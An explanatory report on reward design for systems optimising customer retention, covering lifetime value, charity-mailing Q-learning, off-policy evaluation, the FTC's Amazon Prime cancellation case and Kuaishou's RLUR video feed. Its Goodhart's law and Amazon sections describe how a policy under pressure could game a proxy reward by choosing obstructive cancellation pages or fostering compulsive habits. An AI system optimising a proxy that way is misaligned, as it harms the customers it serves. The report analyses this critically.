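# Reward design for reinforcement learning systems that optimise customer retention

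## What it means to reward a system for keeping customers

Businesses that sell subscriptions, or that sell advertising around a free product, depend on customers who stay. Many of them let software decide which film to show a customer first, which discount to email or how a chatbot replies. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training such software. Engineers choose a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the software to increase the total reward over time, without the engineers specifying the right decision in each case. If the number measures whether customers come back, keep paying or keep talking, it is a retention reward. Retention is attractive to optimise because customers tend to stay with products that serve them well, although they also stay for other reasons.

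### A subscription as a learning problem

Suppose an audiobook service earns a margin of $10 a month from each subscriber. When its software makes a decision, the state is the information it has about the subscriber, such as how long she has been a member, which books she finished and whether she opened the last email. The software then takes an action, such as putting a thriller at the top of her screen, sending a reminder, offering a free month or showing a particular version of the cancellation page. The policy is the rule that picks an action given the state. The software then receives a reward, say $10 if she renews and nothing if she leaves, and a new state, since she has now been a member for longer and may have finished the thriller. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe the same loop for software that sends health prompts to a patient's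 phone, where poor delivery can lead the patient to delete the app.

Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, with less weight on later ones. Li (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes this sum as the present reward, plus γ times the next, plus γ² times the one after, and so on, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 a month, a payment a year away counts for about 89% of a payment today. Gazi and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues at each step, which gives the policy an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 months in this case. That interpretation is close to literal for a subscription, which can stop at the end of any month.

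Many systems solve an easier problem, the contextual bandit. A bandit also has a state and picks an action, but its designers assume that the action affects only the reward that follows, not the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives online advertising as an application, where the goal is to raise the share of people who click.

A bandit rewarded on this month's margin never offers the free month, because the offer loses $10. A policy that plans over many steps may well offer it, because its total reward includes later payments from a subscriber who would otherwise have left. But that policy also earns credit for any change to the customer that increases later reward, even a harmful one. A bandit can do harm too, but its training gives no credit for how today's action affects the customer later.

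### Clicks, returns and lifetime value

Engagement is activity during use, such as minutes listened, clicks or messages sent. Retention is whether a customer keeps a subscription or comes back, or how soon she comes back. Churn is when a customer leaves for good. Customer lifetime value is the discounted sum of the profit that the business expects from one customer. A customer can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a member who has forgotten that she subscribes has no engagement but perfect retention. A member who listens for eight hours a day is highly engaged, but she may cost the service more in royalties than she pays.

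Clicks are convenient for training because they are plentiful and arrive within seconds. But misleading covers also attract clicks, and subscribers pay nothing extra for clicking. Renewals are much more closely tied to income, but they come later and can't be credited to any single decision. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) rewarded the feed of the Chinese app Kuaishou for bringing users back sooner, and saw no clear way to divide credit for a return visit among the videos that preceded it. This difficulty is a large part of why firms use reinforcement learning to improve retention.

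Companies also have a financial reason to reward retention. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, cite an estimate by Gupta, Lehmann and Stuart that a 1% rise in the retention rate adds roughly 5% to the value of a customer base. Fader and Hardie think such estimates are too low because they apply one average retention rate to every customer. Allowing customers to differ in how likely they are to leave raised the estimated gain from 5.0% to 6.5% in one real data set and from 3.0% to 4.9% in another.

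The simplest formula for lifetime value (LTV) shows where the leverage comes from. Let m be the monthly margin, r the probability that a subscriber renews in any month and d the monthly discount factor. She pays m at once. With probability r she pays again a month later, and that payment counts for d times as much, so it adds m·r·d. The month after adds m·(r·d)², and the series sums to

LTV = m + m(rd) + m(rd)² + … = m / (1 − r d)

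With m = 10, d = 0.99 and r = 0.90, the value is 10 / 0.109, or about $91.7. If r rises to 0.95, the value is 10 / 0.0595, or about $168.1. Five more renewals per hundred subscribers each month make each subscriber worth 83% more, because half as many leave each month and the average subscription lasts twenty months instead of ten. A free month that permanently secured this increase would cost $10 and bring in about $76.

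In the formula, r·d takes the place of γ in the reinforcement learning sum. Engineers usually fix γ in advance, and the policy can't change it. Here, however, r is the customer's probability of staying, which the policy's actions can change. A policy can therefore raise its total by keeping customers for more months, without making any month more profitable.

In practice, renewal rates are not constant, which complicates the reward. Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)*, analyse a cohort of 1,000 annual subscribers, of whom 631 remain in the second year, 468 in the third, 382 in the fourth and 326 in the fifth. At $100 a year and a 10% discount rate, these five observed years are worth $247 per customer. Adding the projected value of later years raises the figure to $362. Nearly a third of that lifetime value is a forecast,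 so a company that uses it to reward a policy is relying partly on the output of another model.

The second complication is that a rising renewal rate, such as that cohort's climb from 63% to 85%, doesn't necessarily mean customers are growing more satisfied. In their earlier paper, Fader and Hardie produced a similar climb, from 63% to 80%, with customers whose renewal probabilities never change. A third of them renew with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. The customers who are more likely to leave tend to go first, which raises the average renewal rate among those who remain.

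### Four ways to keep a customer

Suppose two teams at the audiobook service each raise r from 0.90 to 0.95 at the same cost. One hires better narrators and repairs the search function, and half of the people who would have left each month decide to stay. The other removes the cancel button and makes subscribers phone on weekday mornings to cancel, and half of the people who would have left give up trying. Lifetime value is $168.1 in both cases. The formula has no term for why a customer stays, so a policy trained on this reward gets equal credit for either method, and training will favour whichever is cheaper or is found first.

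A subscriber who stays for twenty months because she cannot work out how to cancel counts as a success throughout. Trapped customers may get angry, eventually leave and warn their friends. Their departures would lower r in later months, but the loss of friends who never signed up would not be recorded, because the sum covers only customers.

Habit and emotional dependence can also raise retention, and they fall between better service and obstructed exit. A subscriber with a habit opens the app every evening because she opened it yesterday, perhaps prompted by a reminder or a count of consecutive days, and never asks herself whether the hour was worth it. A subscriber who is emotionally dependent relies on the product for comfort or company, and staying away hurts. Chatbots that talk like a friend are the obvious place to look for this dependence. In practice, the four routes to retention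 overlap. A dependent customer may also be getting good service, and a habit of daily practice may be what somebody wanted from a language course, so knowing why customers stay does not always settle whether anything is wrong.

Endorsement comes closer to settling the question. A customer endorses a system if, when informed and reflecting, she approves of how it has affected her. "Informed" means that she knows, for instance, that the software times its reminders for the hour when she finds them hardest to ignore. "Reflecting" rules out an impulse at one in the morning. She must approve of the effect on her own life, so liking the narrators is not enough.

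Nobody can observe this directly. Surveys provide cheap indirect evidence, but they mostly reach people who still use the product and choose to answer, and the answers vary with how and when the questions are asked. A more serious problem is preference shift, a change in what a customer wants that the system itself has caused, because that change may also affect her answers.

A wish to use a service less is harder to dismiss as talk when people pay to commit to it. A subscriber who pays for a tool that locks her out after an hour is rejecting some of her own use. But low sales of such tools are weak evidence that many users are content, because people who would like to cut down may not know the tools exist, may be unable to afford them, or may rely on willpower.

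Later regret is another kind of evidence. A former subscriber who is asked a year after leaving whether she wishes she had left sooner can look back on the experience after some time away. But her answer comes too late to help her, her memory of the experience may have changed, and the sample excludes people who never left. Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, which is a reason to collect more than one kind.

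### Training, selection and Goodhart's law

A company can truthfully say that it does not train on retention and still optimise retention when it chooses which system to release. For example, the audiobook service might train twenty policies to increase the number of chapters that subscribers finish, test each on a random group of subscribers for a month, and release to all subscribers the one with the highest renewal rate. The number of chapters finished is the training reward. The renewal rate is a selection metric, a measure for choosing between systems after training. The commercial goal, perhaps higher profit for the year, may differ from both.

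Choosing between candidates is a form of optimisation because the candidates differ, partly by accident. If one of the twenty happens to send reminders that build a compulsive habit, or to bury the cancellation link, and renewals rise as a result, the comparison selects it even though no training step encouraged this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of both training and choosing. A large model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models trained on its verdicts served as the proxy, the measurable quantity rewarded in place of the one wanted. The researchers either used reinforcement learning to raise a language model's proxy score, or left the model unchanged, drew n answers from it and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell.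 The experiment was synthetic and chose between answers rather than whole products, so it supports the mechanism but gives no figure for a retention test.

Reinforcement learning can move a system much further from its starting model than choosing the best of several answers does, because each step starts where the last one ended. For the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues give the distance from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2 for twenty candidates and only about 6 for a thousand. Some of the same accumulation occurs when a firm builds its next twenty candidates from the previous winner.

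Measurement error also accounts for part of the apparent gain. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues analyse, true quality and error both follow bell curves, and if the two curves have equal spread, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that reward optimisation as a whole behaves much like picking the best of many random draws using noisy feedback. The feedback limits the real gain, and that limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising further once the limit is reached risks making the results worse.

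This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, whose 1975 remark *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a sensible proxy can fail. A system has three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks them correctly, scoring them 0.62 and 0.48. The third occurs 2% of the time and is the worst, at 0.4, but an irrelevant feature raises its proxy score to 0.64, the highest of the three. Moderate optimisation mostly shifts weight towards the best output, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. Unlimited optimisation puts all the weight on the third output, and acceptability falls to 0.4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove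 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the amount of damage to expect depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. In retention, the two common outputs correspond to ordinary recommendations and reminders, among which renewals and satisfaction may well rise together. The third corresponds to something like a cancellation page that doesn't let customers cancel, which is rare in the old data but very good for renewals, so a policy under enough pressure to raise renewals could find it.

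## Marketing and subscriptions: policies rewarded for customer lifetime value

Charities and catalogue firms write to the same people for years. A letter that raises nothing this month may lead to a gift at Christmas, or it may finally irritate the donor. Marketers usually chose recipients for each mailing separately, based on who was likely to respond to it. In 2002 Edwin Pednault, Naoki Abe and Bianca Zadrozny used reinforcement learning to plan the whole series at once. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, credit them with the first approach directly related to their own.

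### Letters to lapsed donors

Pednault and his colleagues used batch Q-learning. "Batch" means that the method learns from a fixed record of past mailings and sends no new ones. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect if the charity takes that action now and the best available action at every later step. The method starts from rough guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

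new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the donor's state, a the mailing she received, r the donation that followed and s′ her next state. The term with "max" is the value of the best action in that next state, and η is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate for sending a card to a certain kind of donor is $5. One such donor gives nothing but moves into a state where the best letter is worth $8. With γ at 0.9, the target value for the card is 0.9 × $8, or $7.20. With η at 0.1, the estimate rises from $5 to $5.22, although the card raised no money itself. Over many passes through the data, donations raise the estimated value of the letters that came before them.

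In *Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tkachenko (2015) pointed out that when the reward is money, the Q-value is the customer's lifetime value from that moment on, assuming the firm acts optimally afterwards. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore maximises lifetime value directly.

Much of this early work used one public data set, from a mailing campaign by PVA, a charity for American veterans with spinal cord injuries or disease. It covers 95,412 lapsed donors over 23 periods. Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, described each donor's state with five numbers: how recently she gave, how often she gives, her average gift, how many letters she received in the last six months and how many she has received in all. The policy could send one of eleven kinds of mailing or send nothing.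 The reward was the donation that followed, from $0 to $1,000.

Li and colleagues trained and tested their policies in a simulator built from the records. A network that predicted the next donation from the donor's current state alone earned an average of $8.10 per step. A recurrent network, which also uses a summary of the donor's history, earned $9.03 without planning ahead. The best model combined a recurrent network with Q-learning, which plans for later donations, and earned $9.66. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from using the donor's history, and the rest, a 7% gain over the recurrent network, came from planning. These amounts are useful for comparing the methods within the simulator, but not as forecasts. The average in the real data was only $1.80 per mailing, according to Tkachenko.

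The advantage of planning also depended on how the training data were collected. When Li and colleagues trained on the mailings the charity had actually chosen, every model did worse, and the reinforcement learning models fell behind those that only predicted the next donation. The charity seemed to have sent everyone the same mailing in a given period, so its records could not show how a donor would have responded to a different one then. This gap affects Q-learning more because it projects its errors many steps into the future.

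The same gap undermines a result in Tkachenko's paper. Donors responded 30.9% of the time when the charity happened to send what his model recommended, and 11.8% of the time otherwise. Li and colleagues call this kind of test "fundamentally flawed". They imagine a model that has learned to predict what the charity will send, and that recommends the same mailing when the donor is generous and a different one when the donor is not. It would score very well on this test, but there would be no reason to expect it to raise more money than the charity's existing practice.

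In all this work the reward is money received. A donor who gives out of guilt, or who gives and wishes the letters would stop, counts the same as one who gives gladly. In Tkachenko's model, too many contacts reduced donations, so including the number of past letters in the state helps a little. But this restrains the policy only once donors are irritated enough to give less.

*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions* (Silver, Newnham and colleagues, 2013) addresses another problem, which is how to learn from many customers at once when each relationship may run for months. Software that waits for a relationship to end before learning from it can't use this month's experience in most of this month's decisions. Silver and colleagues used a variant of temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning. It updates its estimates after each step, so one customer's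 response can inform the next decision about another customer. They tested it in simulations of a website and an email campaign, generated from 300,000 customer records. Four of the five researchers are also inventors on a patent, *Online asynchronous reinforcement learning from concurrent customer histories* (Barker, McFall and colleagues, 2014), which now belongs to Nice Systems Technologies UK. The patent suggests commercial interest, but it doesn't show whether anybody used the method on real customers.

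### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

Theocharous and two colleagues, all at Adobe's research arm, applied the idea to the offers that banks show on their websites. The state included the visitor's number of visits, the time since her last visit, the offers she had already seen, her past clicks, her location and demographic data such as age and income. The action was the choice of offer, and the reward was 1 if she clicked and 0 if she didn't. The discount factor γ was 0.9. The first bank supplied a month of data with seven offers and about 200,000 interactions, about 20,000 of them from a random policy. The second supplied four million interactions with twelve offers, 250,000 of them from a random policy.

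Most advertising systems at the time treated every visit as if it came from a new person, and their builders judged them by click-through rate, which is clicks divided by visits. Theocharous and colleagues divided clicks by visitors instead and called the result lifetime value. They compare the two measures using two invented policies. Under the first, half of the visitors click at once and nobody comes back, so both measures equal 0.5. Under the second, four visitors make seventeen visits between them and click six times, which gives a click-through rate of 0.35 and a lifetime value of 1.5. The second policy has the lower click-through rate because its visitors came back, which increased the number of visits.

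In the data from both banks, the policy trained on immediate clicks got the most clicks per visit, and the policy trained with Q-learning got the most clicks per visitor. However, recurring visits made up only about 5% of the data, so there was little long-term behaviour to learn from. "Lifetime value" here means a discounted count of clicks. The reward did not include profit, so a click from someone who misread an offer counted as much as a click from someone who wanted a mortgage.

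These papers are now dated, and none reports a live trial of a learned policy on real customers. Large-scale email marketers have since used contextual bandits, a simpler method, and checked them with A/B tests.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation lets a bank use data from an older policy to estimate how well a new one would work before trying it on customers. The most common technique, importance weighting, weights past customers by how likely the new policy would have been to treat them the same way.

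Suppose the audiobook service has been offering a free month at random to a quarter of its subscribers. A new policy would offer it to three quarters of them. The service has records for three people over three months, at a margin of $10 a month:

| Customer | What she or he received | Margin over three months | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Weighted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
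| Anna | Free month, then stayed | $20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | $60 |
| Ben | No offer, stayed | $30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | $10 |
| Carla | No offer, left at once | $0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | $0 |

The weight is the chance under the new policy divided by the chance under the old one. People like Anna would be three times as common under the new policy, so her result counts three times. The plain average under the old policy is $50 / 3, or about $16.67. The estimate for the new policy is $70 / 3, or about $23.33.

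With enough customers, this estimate is right on average if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. The charity's mailings fail this condition. If everyone received the Christmas card in December, we can't use weights to estimate what a thank-you note would have done. Theocharous and colleagues avoided the problem by evaluating their policies on customers who the banks had assigned random offers. They also made their own policies choose a random offer 10% of the time, because a policy is easier to evaluate when it resembles the one that produced the data.

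The estimate is also very unstable. If Anna had left immediately, it would have dropped from $23.33 to $3.33. The weights multiply over several decisions, so a customer who received the free month twice would have a weight of 9, and one who received it ten times would have a weight of 59,049. Theocharous and colleagues reduced the problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it, which keeps the estimate right on average and makes it less erratic, although a few customers can still dominate the result.

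For this reason they reported a lower confidence bound, a value that the policy's true performance should exceed with a chosen level of confidence. One version uses Student's t-test:

lower bound = average − t × s / √n

Here n is the number of customers, s is the standard deviation of the weighted results and t is a number that depends on n and the confidence required. For Anna, Ben and Carla at 95% confidence, the bound is about −$31, which is useless because the margin in this example can't fall below zero. With 300 customers in the same proportions, the average is still $23.33, but the bound rises to about $20.80. That is well above the old policy's $16.67, so the service would have grounds to try the new one. A bank with a high average from a few lucky customers would not have the same grounds.

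Theocharous and colleagues also used the bound to choose a policy during training, because a later round of their version of Q-learning can produce a worse policy than an earlier one. They computed the bound after each round on one group of customers and kept the policy with the best bound. They then evaluated that policy on a separate group, so that a score that was high by chance in the first group would not inflate the final result. The bound still measured the same clicks that the training rewarded.

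The strength of the guarantee depends on the method. Theocharous and colleagues call only one of their three bounds "safe", because it relies on no false assumption, but it is the loosest and needs the most data. The other two are tighter but can be wrong more often than their stated confidence implies. One uses a t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. The other uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed customers and assumes that future results will be distributed like past ones.

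Even the safe bound covers only the stated reward. It is a lower limit on the clicks or dollars the policy will probably earn from customers like those in the data, and it doesn't measure whether those customers benefited. If one of the actions were a page that made cancelling harder, and customers who saw it renewed more often, the method would rate the page as an improvement with high confidence. More data would tighten the bound but wouldn't show whether the page was good for customers.

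### Discounts for people who threaten to leave

Retention offers create a less obvious problem. A discount is wasted on somebody who would have stayed anyway, so a reward for lifetime value favours giving discounts only to customers who seem about to leave. Suppose the audiobook service has 1,000 subscribers, and in one quarter 100 of them open the cancellation page, all intending to cancel. The policy offers each of them three months at half price, and 60 accept. Each pays $15 instead of nothing, which brings in $900. The other 900 subscribers keep paying $30 for the same books.

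The next quarter, another 100 people want to leave, but 150 contented subscribers also open the cancellation page because friends have told them about the offer. These subscribers would have paid $30 and now pay $15, so the service loses $2,250 on them. It gains $900 from the 60 people who would otherwise have left, which leaves it $1,350 worse off than if it had offered nothing. Meanwhile, the offer's apparent success rate, the share of people who stay after seeing it, rises from 60% in the first quarter to 84% (210 of 250) in the second.

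If a policy sometimes withholds the offer at random, the records will show that most of these customers stay without it. Otherwise, every customer who was bluffing about leaving looks like one the offer retained. Planning over a customer's lifetime helps in one respect because it counts the cost of giving the same person repeated discounts, but it doesn't capture the effect of that person telling friends about them. Theocharous and colleagues, for example, treat visitors as independent of one another, which means one customer's discount cannot affect another's behaviour.

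Better estimates would save the service money but would not settle whether subscribers approve of the arrangement. Someone who was about to leave and got half price probably does. A loyal subscriber pays double because she never complained, and the policy would still charge her the most even if it predicted perfectly who was bluffing. Her objection affects the reward only if she finds out and leaves.

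### Amazon Prime's cancellation pages

A company can also keep subscribers by making it hard to leave. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime, its membership for fast delivery and video. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) puts the price at $14.99 a month or $139 a year and Prime's subscription revenue at $25 billion a year. It describes increasing subscriber numbers as Prime's primary business goal, which this report classes as a commercial goal. The public version redacts the measure Amazon used to judge the department that ran Prime.

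Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad". According to the complaint, its primary purpose was to thwart subscribers who wanted to cancel. To reach it, subscribers had to open the "Account & Lists" menu and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh entry in the third column, according to *More on Amazon's devious practices* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the relevant paragraph. On the next page, they had to click "Manage Membership" to see three more options. The button labelled "End Membership" "did not end membership", according to the lawsuit as quoted by Vice, but took them to the start of the Iliad process.

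The pages that followed gave her many ways to abandon the cancellation. Fortune (2023) describes a menu of Prime benefits that took her out of the cancellation process if she clicked on it. Other pages, according to Courthouse News, offered a discounted price or the option to turn off automatic renewal. She had to get through all of them before her membership ended. By the FTC's count, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to join. In a release on its amended complaint, the FTC said that company policy also required customer service staff to send callers to the online process, although the staff could cancel the membership themselves.

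The best-known retention figure comes from internal documents obtained by the news site Insider, rather than from the complaint. Vice reports that they showed cancellations falling by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. At the audiobook service from the previous section, 14% fewer monthly departures would raise a subscriber's lifetime value from about $92 to $105. The timing doesn't prove that Iliad caused the fall, and the figure doesn't separate people who gladly took a discount from people who gave up halfway through cancelling. A retention reward would contain this kind of number, so it wouldn't distinguish the two groups either.

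The complaint alleges that three executives, Neil Lindsay, Russell Grandinetti and Jamil Ghani, slowed or rejected changes that would have simplified the Iliad cancellation process because those changes hurt Amazon's profits. It makes a similar allegation about sign-up, where unclear pages enrolled people without their knowledge. The FTC's release on the amended complaint quotes a draft internal memo in which "clarifying" enrolment was not the "right approach" because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. Difficult cancellation and unclear enrolment both raise retention in ways customers would probably not endorse.

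Amazon disputed the case, and in 2023 a spokesperson told Vice that the FTC's claims were "false on the facts". The two sides settled on 25 September 2025, which the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes was the second day of an expected thirty-day trial. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt, and that Amazon said it works "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

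The FTC announced that under the settlement Amazon would pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Amazon must give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, and state the price, the dates of charges and the renewal terms during sign-up. Subscribers must be able to cancel by the method they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. Amazon must also pay for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions* reports that the terms last ten years and that Grandinetti was dropped from the case. Amazon maintained in a statement carried by California Insider that the terms largely match the process it had already used for several years.

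According to the FTC, people designed these pages, and executives kept them after weighing the effect on profit. The FTC does not allege that a reinforcement learning policy designed or chose any of them. The case still shows which actions a retention reward would favour if they were available. A policy rewarded for renewals and given a choice between a one-click cancellation page and the Iliad pages could learn to pick Iliad without planning ahead or understanding customers. A contextual bandit would be enough, because the effect appears at the next payment. If subscribers saw the two versions at random, off-policy evaluation would probably favour Iliad by a comfortable margin, even at the lower bound of the estimate.

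### Rules on cancellation

The law in this area limits what companies may do to customers but lets them measure and reward retention. The FTC sued Amazon under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*, the act requires sellers of renewing subscriptions to disclose the material terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The act leaves the meaning of "simple" open to argument. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a more specific "click-to-cancel" rule, which required cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. The Amazon settlement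 imposes much the same standard, but only on Amazon.

From 19 June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 requires businesses that make contracts online to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function. This function covers the legal right to withdraw, which normally lasts fourteen days. After that, a subscriber's right to cancel depends largely on national law. Since July 2022, for example, Germany has required a cancellation button on websites that sell subscriptions. A firm that lets a policy choose among cancellation pages would have to remove those that are unlawful in each country from the policy's set of actions, because a reward for renewals does not penalise their use.

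## Kuaishou: a video feed rewarded for bringing users back sooner

Users of a free video app can leave without cancelling a subscription, and the app can't show them another advertisement until they open it again. Cai and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Kuaishou, describe the number of people who use a short-video app each day as its "core value". They trained part of Kuaishou's feed to shorten the time between visits, and named the method Reinforcement Learning for User Retention, or RLUR. Kuaishou had fully launched RLUR by the time they published the method in 2023.

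### Eight weights and a gap

A session starts when a user opens the app and ends when she leaves. While she scrolls, the app repeatedly requests more videos, and the system returns six each time. The state at each request includes her age, gender and location, the videos from her last three requests and how she responded to them, and the features of the videos available to show next.

The policy's action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, which the system uses to rank candidate videos. Eight other models have already scored each candidate by predicting how long the user will watch, whether the view will be short or long, and whether the user will like the video, follow its creator, forward it, comment on it or visit the creator's page. The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

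Suppose only two of the eight scores matter. A comedy clip scores 0.9 for watch time and 0.1 for comments, while a cookery lesson scores 0.5 and 0.6. With a weight of 4 on watch time and 1 on comments, the clip ranks higher, by 3.7 to 2.6. With the weights reversed, the lesson ranks higher, by 2.9 to 1.3. The policy can therefore considerably change the kind of videos a feed favours, but it can't send reminders or redesign the app.

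Cai and colleagues measure retention by the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. If T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one and so on, training tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ at 0.95. The gap is a penalty, so a smaller total is better. A user who always stays away for ten hours has a total of 200 hours, and one who always stays away for nine has a total of 180. Money does not appear in the formula and, as with lifetime value, neither does the user's reason for staying.

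### Learning from a slow and noisy signal

The Q-learning that charities used for their mailings compares every available action, which is impossible when eight weights can each take any value from 0 to 4. Cai and colleagues instead trained two kinds of neural network. A critic estimates the total of the future gaps that follow from using given weights in a given state. An actor proposes the weights, and training adjusts the actor to lower the critic's estimate. This basic design needed several additions.

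Cai and colleagues apply no discount within a session and a discount factor of 0.95 between sessions, so that later visits still matter in training. Suppose instead that each session had 20 requests and the 0.95 factor applied at every request. From the user's first request, the time between the first and second sessions would count for 38% of its length, the next gap for 14% and the one after that for 5%. With discounting only between sessions, the same three gaps count for 100%, 95% and 90%.

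Even without discounting, the gap arrives only once per session, so the researchers added a second critic, which estimates future watch time plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. These arrive after every request. The second critic also counts a bonus for unfamiliar viewing histories, which encourages the policy to try weights in situations it has rarely met. The actor then minimises

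1.0 × (predicted future gaps) − 1.0 × (predicted future watch time, interactions and novelty)

Training therefore still rewards the deployed policy for watch time as well as quick returns. Cai and colleagues justify this by saying that feedback and return are correlated, but give no figure. The balance between the two parts is also unclear. They measure watch time in seconds and mention no rescaling. If they did none, two minutes of viewing would contribute 120 points, while a single gap, after their adjustment, contributes at most 3. The result would be closer to a watch-time policy with a small correction for return.

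Watch time is also ambiguous. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of YouTube Shorts, points out that the same behaviour can come from enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. A second critic trained on watch time can't distinguish them.

The adjustment to the gap deals with noise. Return times differ between weekdays and weekends, social events disturb them, and some people simply use the app more than others. Cai and colleagues divide each gap by a prediction of it, so that the policy gets credit for bringing a user back sooner than expected. A separate model estimates p, the chance that she will return within a fixed time, which they set at the 60th percentile of all gaps. If that time is ten hours, the predicted gap is

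(1 − p) × 10 hours

This is a cautious prediction. Gaps can't be negative, so the average gap must be at least ten hours multiplied by the chance that the gap lasts ten hours or more.

A regular user with p at 0.8 has a predicted gap of two hours, and an occasional user with p at 0.1 has a predicted gap of nine hours. If the regular user returns after three hours, her ratio is 1.5. If the occasional user returns after nine hours, his ratio is 1, so training treats his longer absence as the better result. The researchers cap the ratio at 3 so that a few very long absences don't dominate the training. As a result, the occasional user gets the same penalty for staying away for 27 hours as for a month. If he deletes the app, no gap is ever recorded, which leaves a loophole in the reward.

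Highly active users return much sooner than others and have different habits. To stop them from dominating training, Cai and colleagues trained one policy for them and another for less active users.

The last addition, soft regularisation, deals with delay. Users take hours or days to return, so the policy has often changed by the time the results come in, and training on outdated behaviour can be unstable. A standard remedy penalises the new policy for departing from the old one, but Cai and colleagues found that this either failed to stabilise training or made the policy learn too little from each example. They instead multiply the actor's loss by a factor that depends on how much more likely an action is under the new policy than under the old one. They say this gives less weight to examples that have shifted further, but the factor in the printed formula never falls below 1, and an action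 that has become twice as likely gets 2.8 times the weight. Either the formula contains an error or it restrains the policy in a way that their explanation doesn't describe.

### Simulated users and real ones

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public set of records from the app. The simulator has three parts, which predict how a user responds to videos, when she leaves and on which of the next ten days she returns. They mainly compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method, a common way to set ranking weights. This method tries many sets of weights, keeps those with the best results and draws the next sets near them. TD3 is a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and the "basic" versions of RLUR learn from gaps alone, without the other additions.

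| Method | Average days until return | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Basic RLUR, counting only the next gap | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Basic RLUR, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Full RLUR improved next-day retention by 3.1 percentage points over the cross-entropy method. Counting later gaps accounts for 0.5 points of this, and the additions together account for 1.7. The experiment didn't test the additions separately, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding watch time.

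For the live test, the researchers randomly assigned Kuaishou users to RLUR or the cross-entropy method. They left out TD3 because its training was unstable. RLUR's advantage grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, but they don't explain the change. After that, users in the RLUR group opened the app 0.450% more often than those in the cross-entropy group. Compared with the same group, daily active users were 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher.

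In the simulator, RLUR had raised next-day retention by 5.3% relative to the cross-entropy method. If the live percentages are also relative, the real effect was a hundred times smaller. The simulator correctly predicted that RLUR would beat the cross-entropy method, so it was useful for choosing between methods, but it predicted the size of the benefit very poorly.

### Why 0.05% counts as a large gain

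Cai and colleagues call these results "quite significant" and say that on short-video platforms an improvement of 0.01% in retention, or 0.1% in daily active users, is statistically significant. They don't report group sizes or confidence intervals, but the claim is plausible for an app this big. If each group had 40 million users and three quarters of them returned the next day, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.01 percentage points between the groups. A relative gain of 0.053% would be about 0.04 points, four times as much.

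A statistically significant gain can still be unimportant, so its commercial value depends on the size of the audience. *SWIM* (2026), a paper on a later ranking method for the same feed, reports that Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users. A 0.2% gain in that audience would add about 800,000 people a day, all of whom see advertisements.

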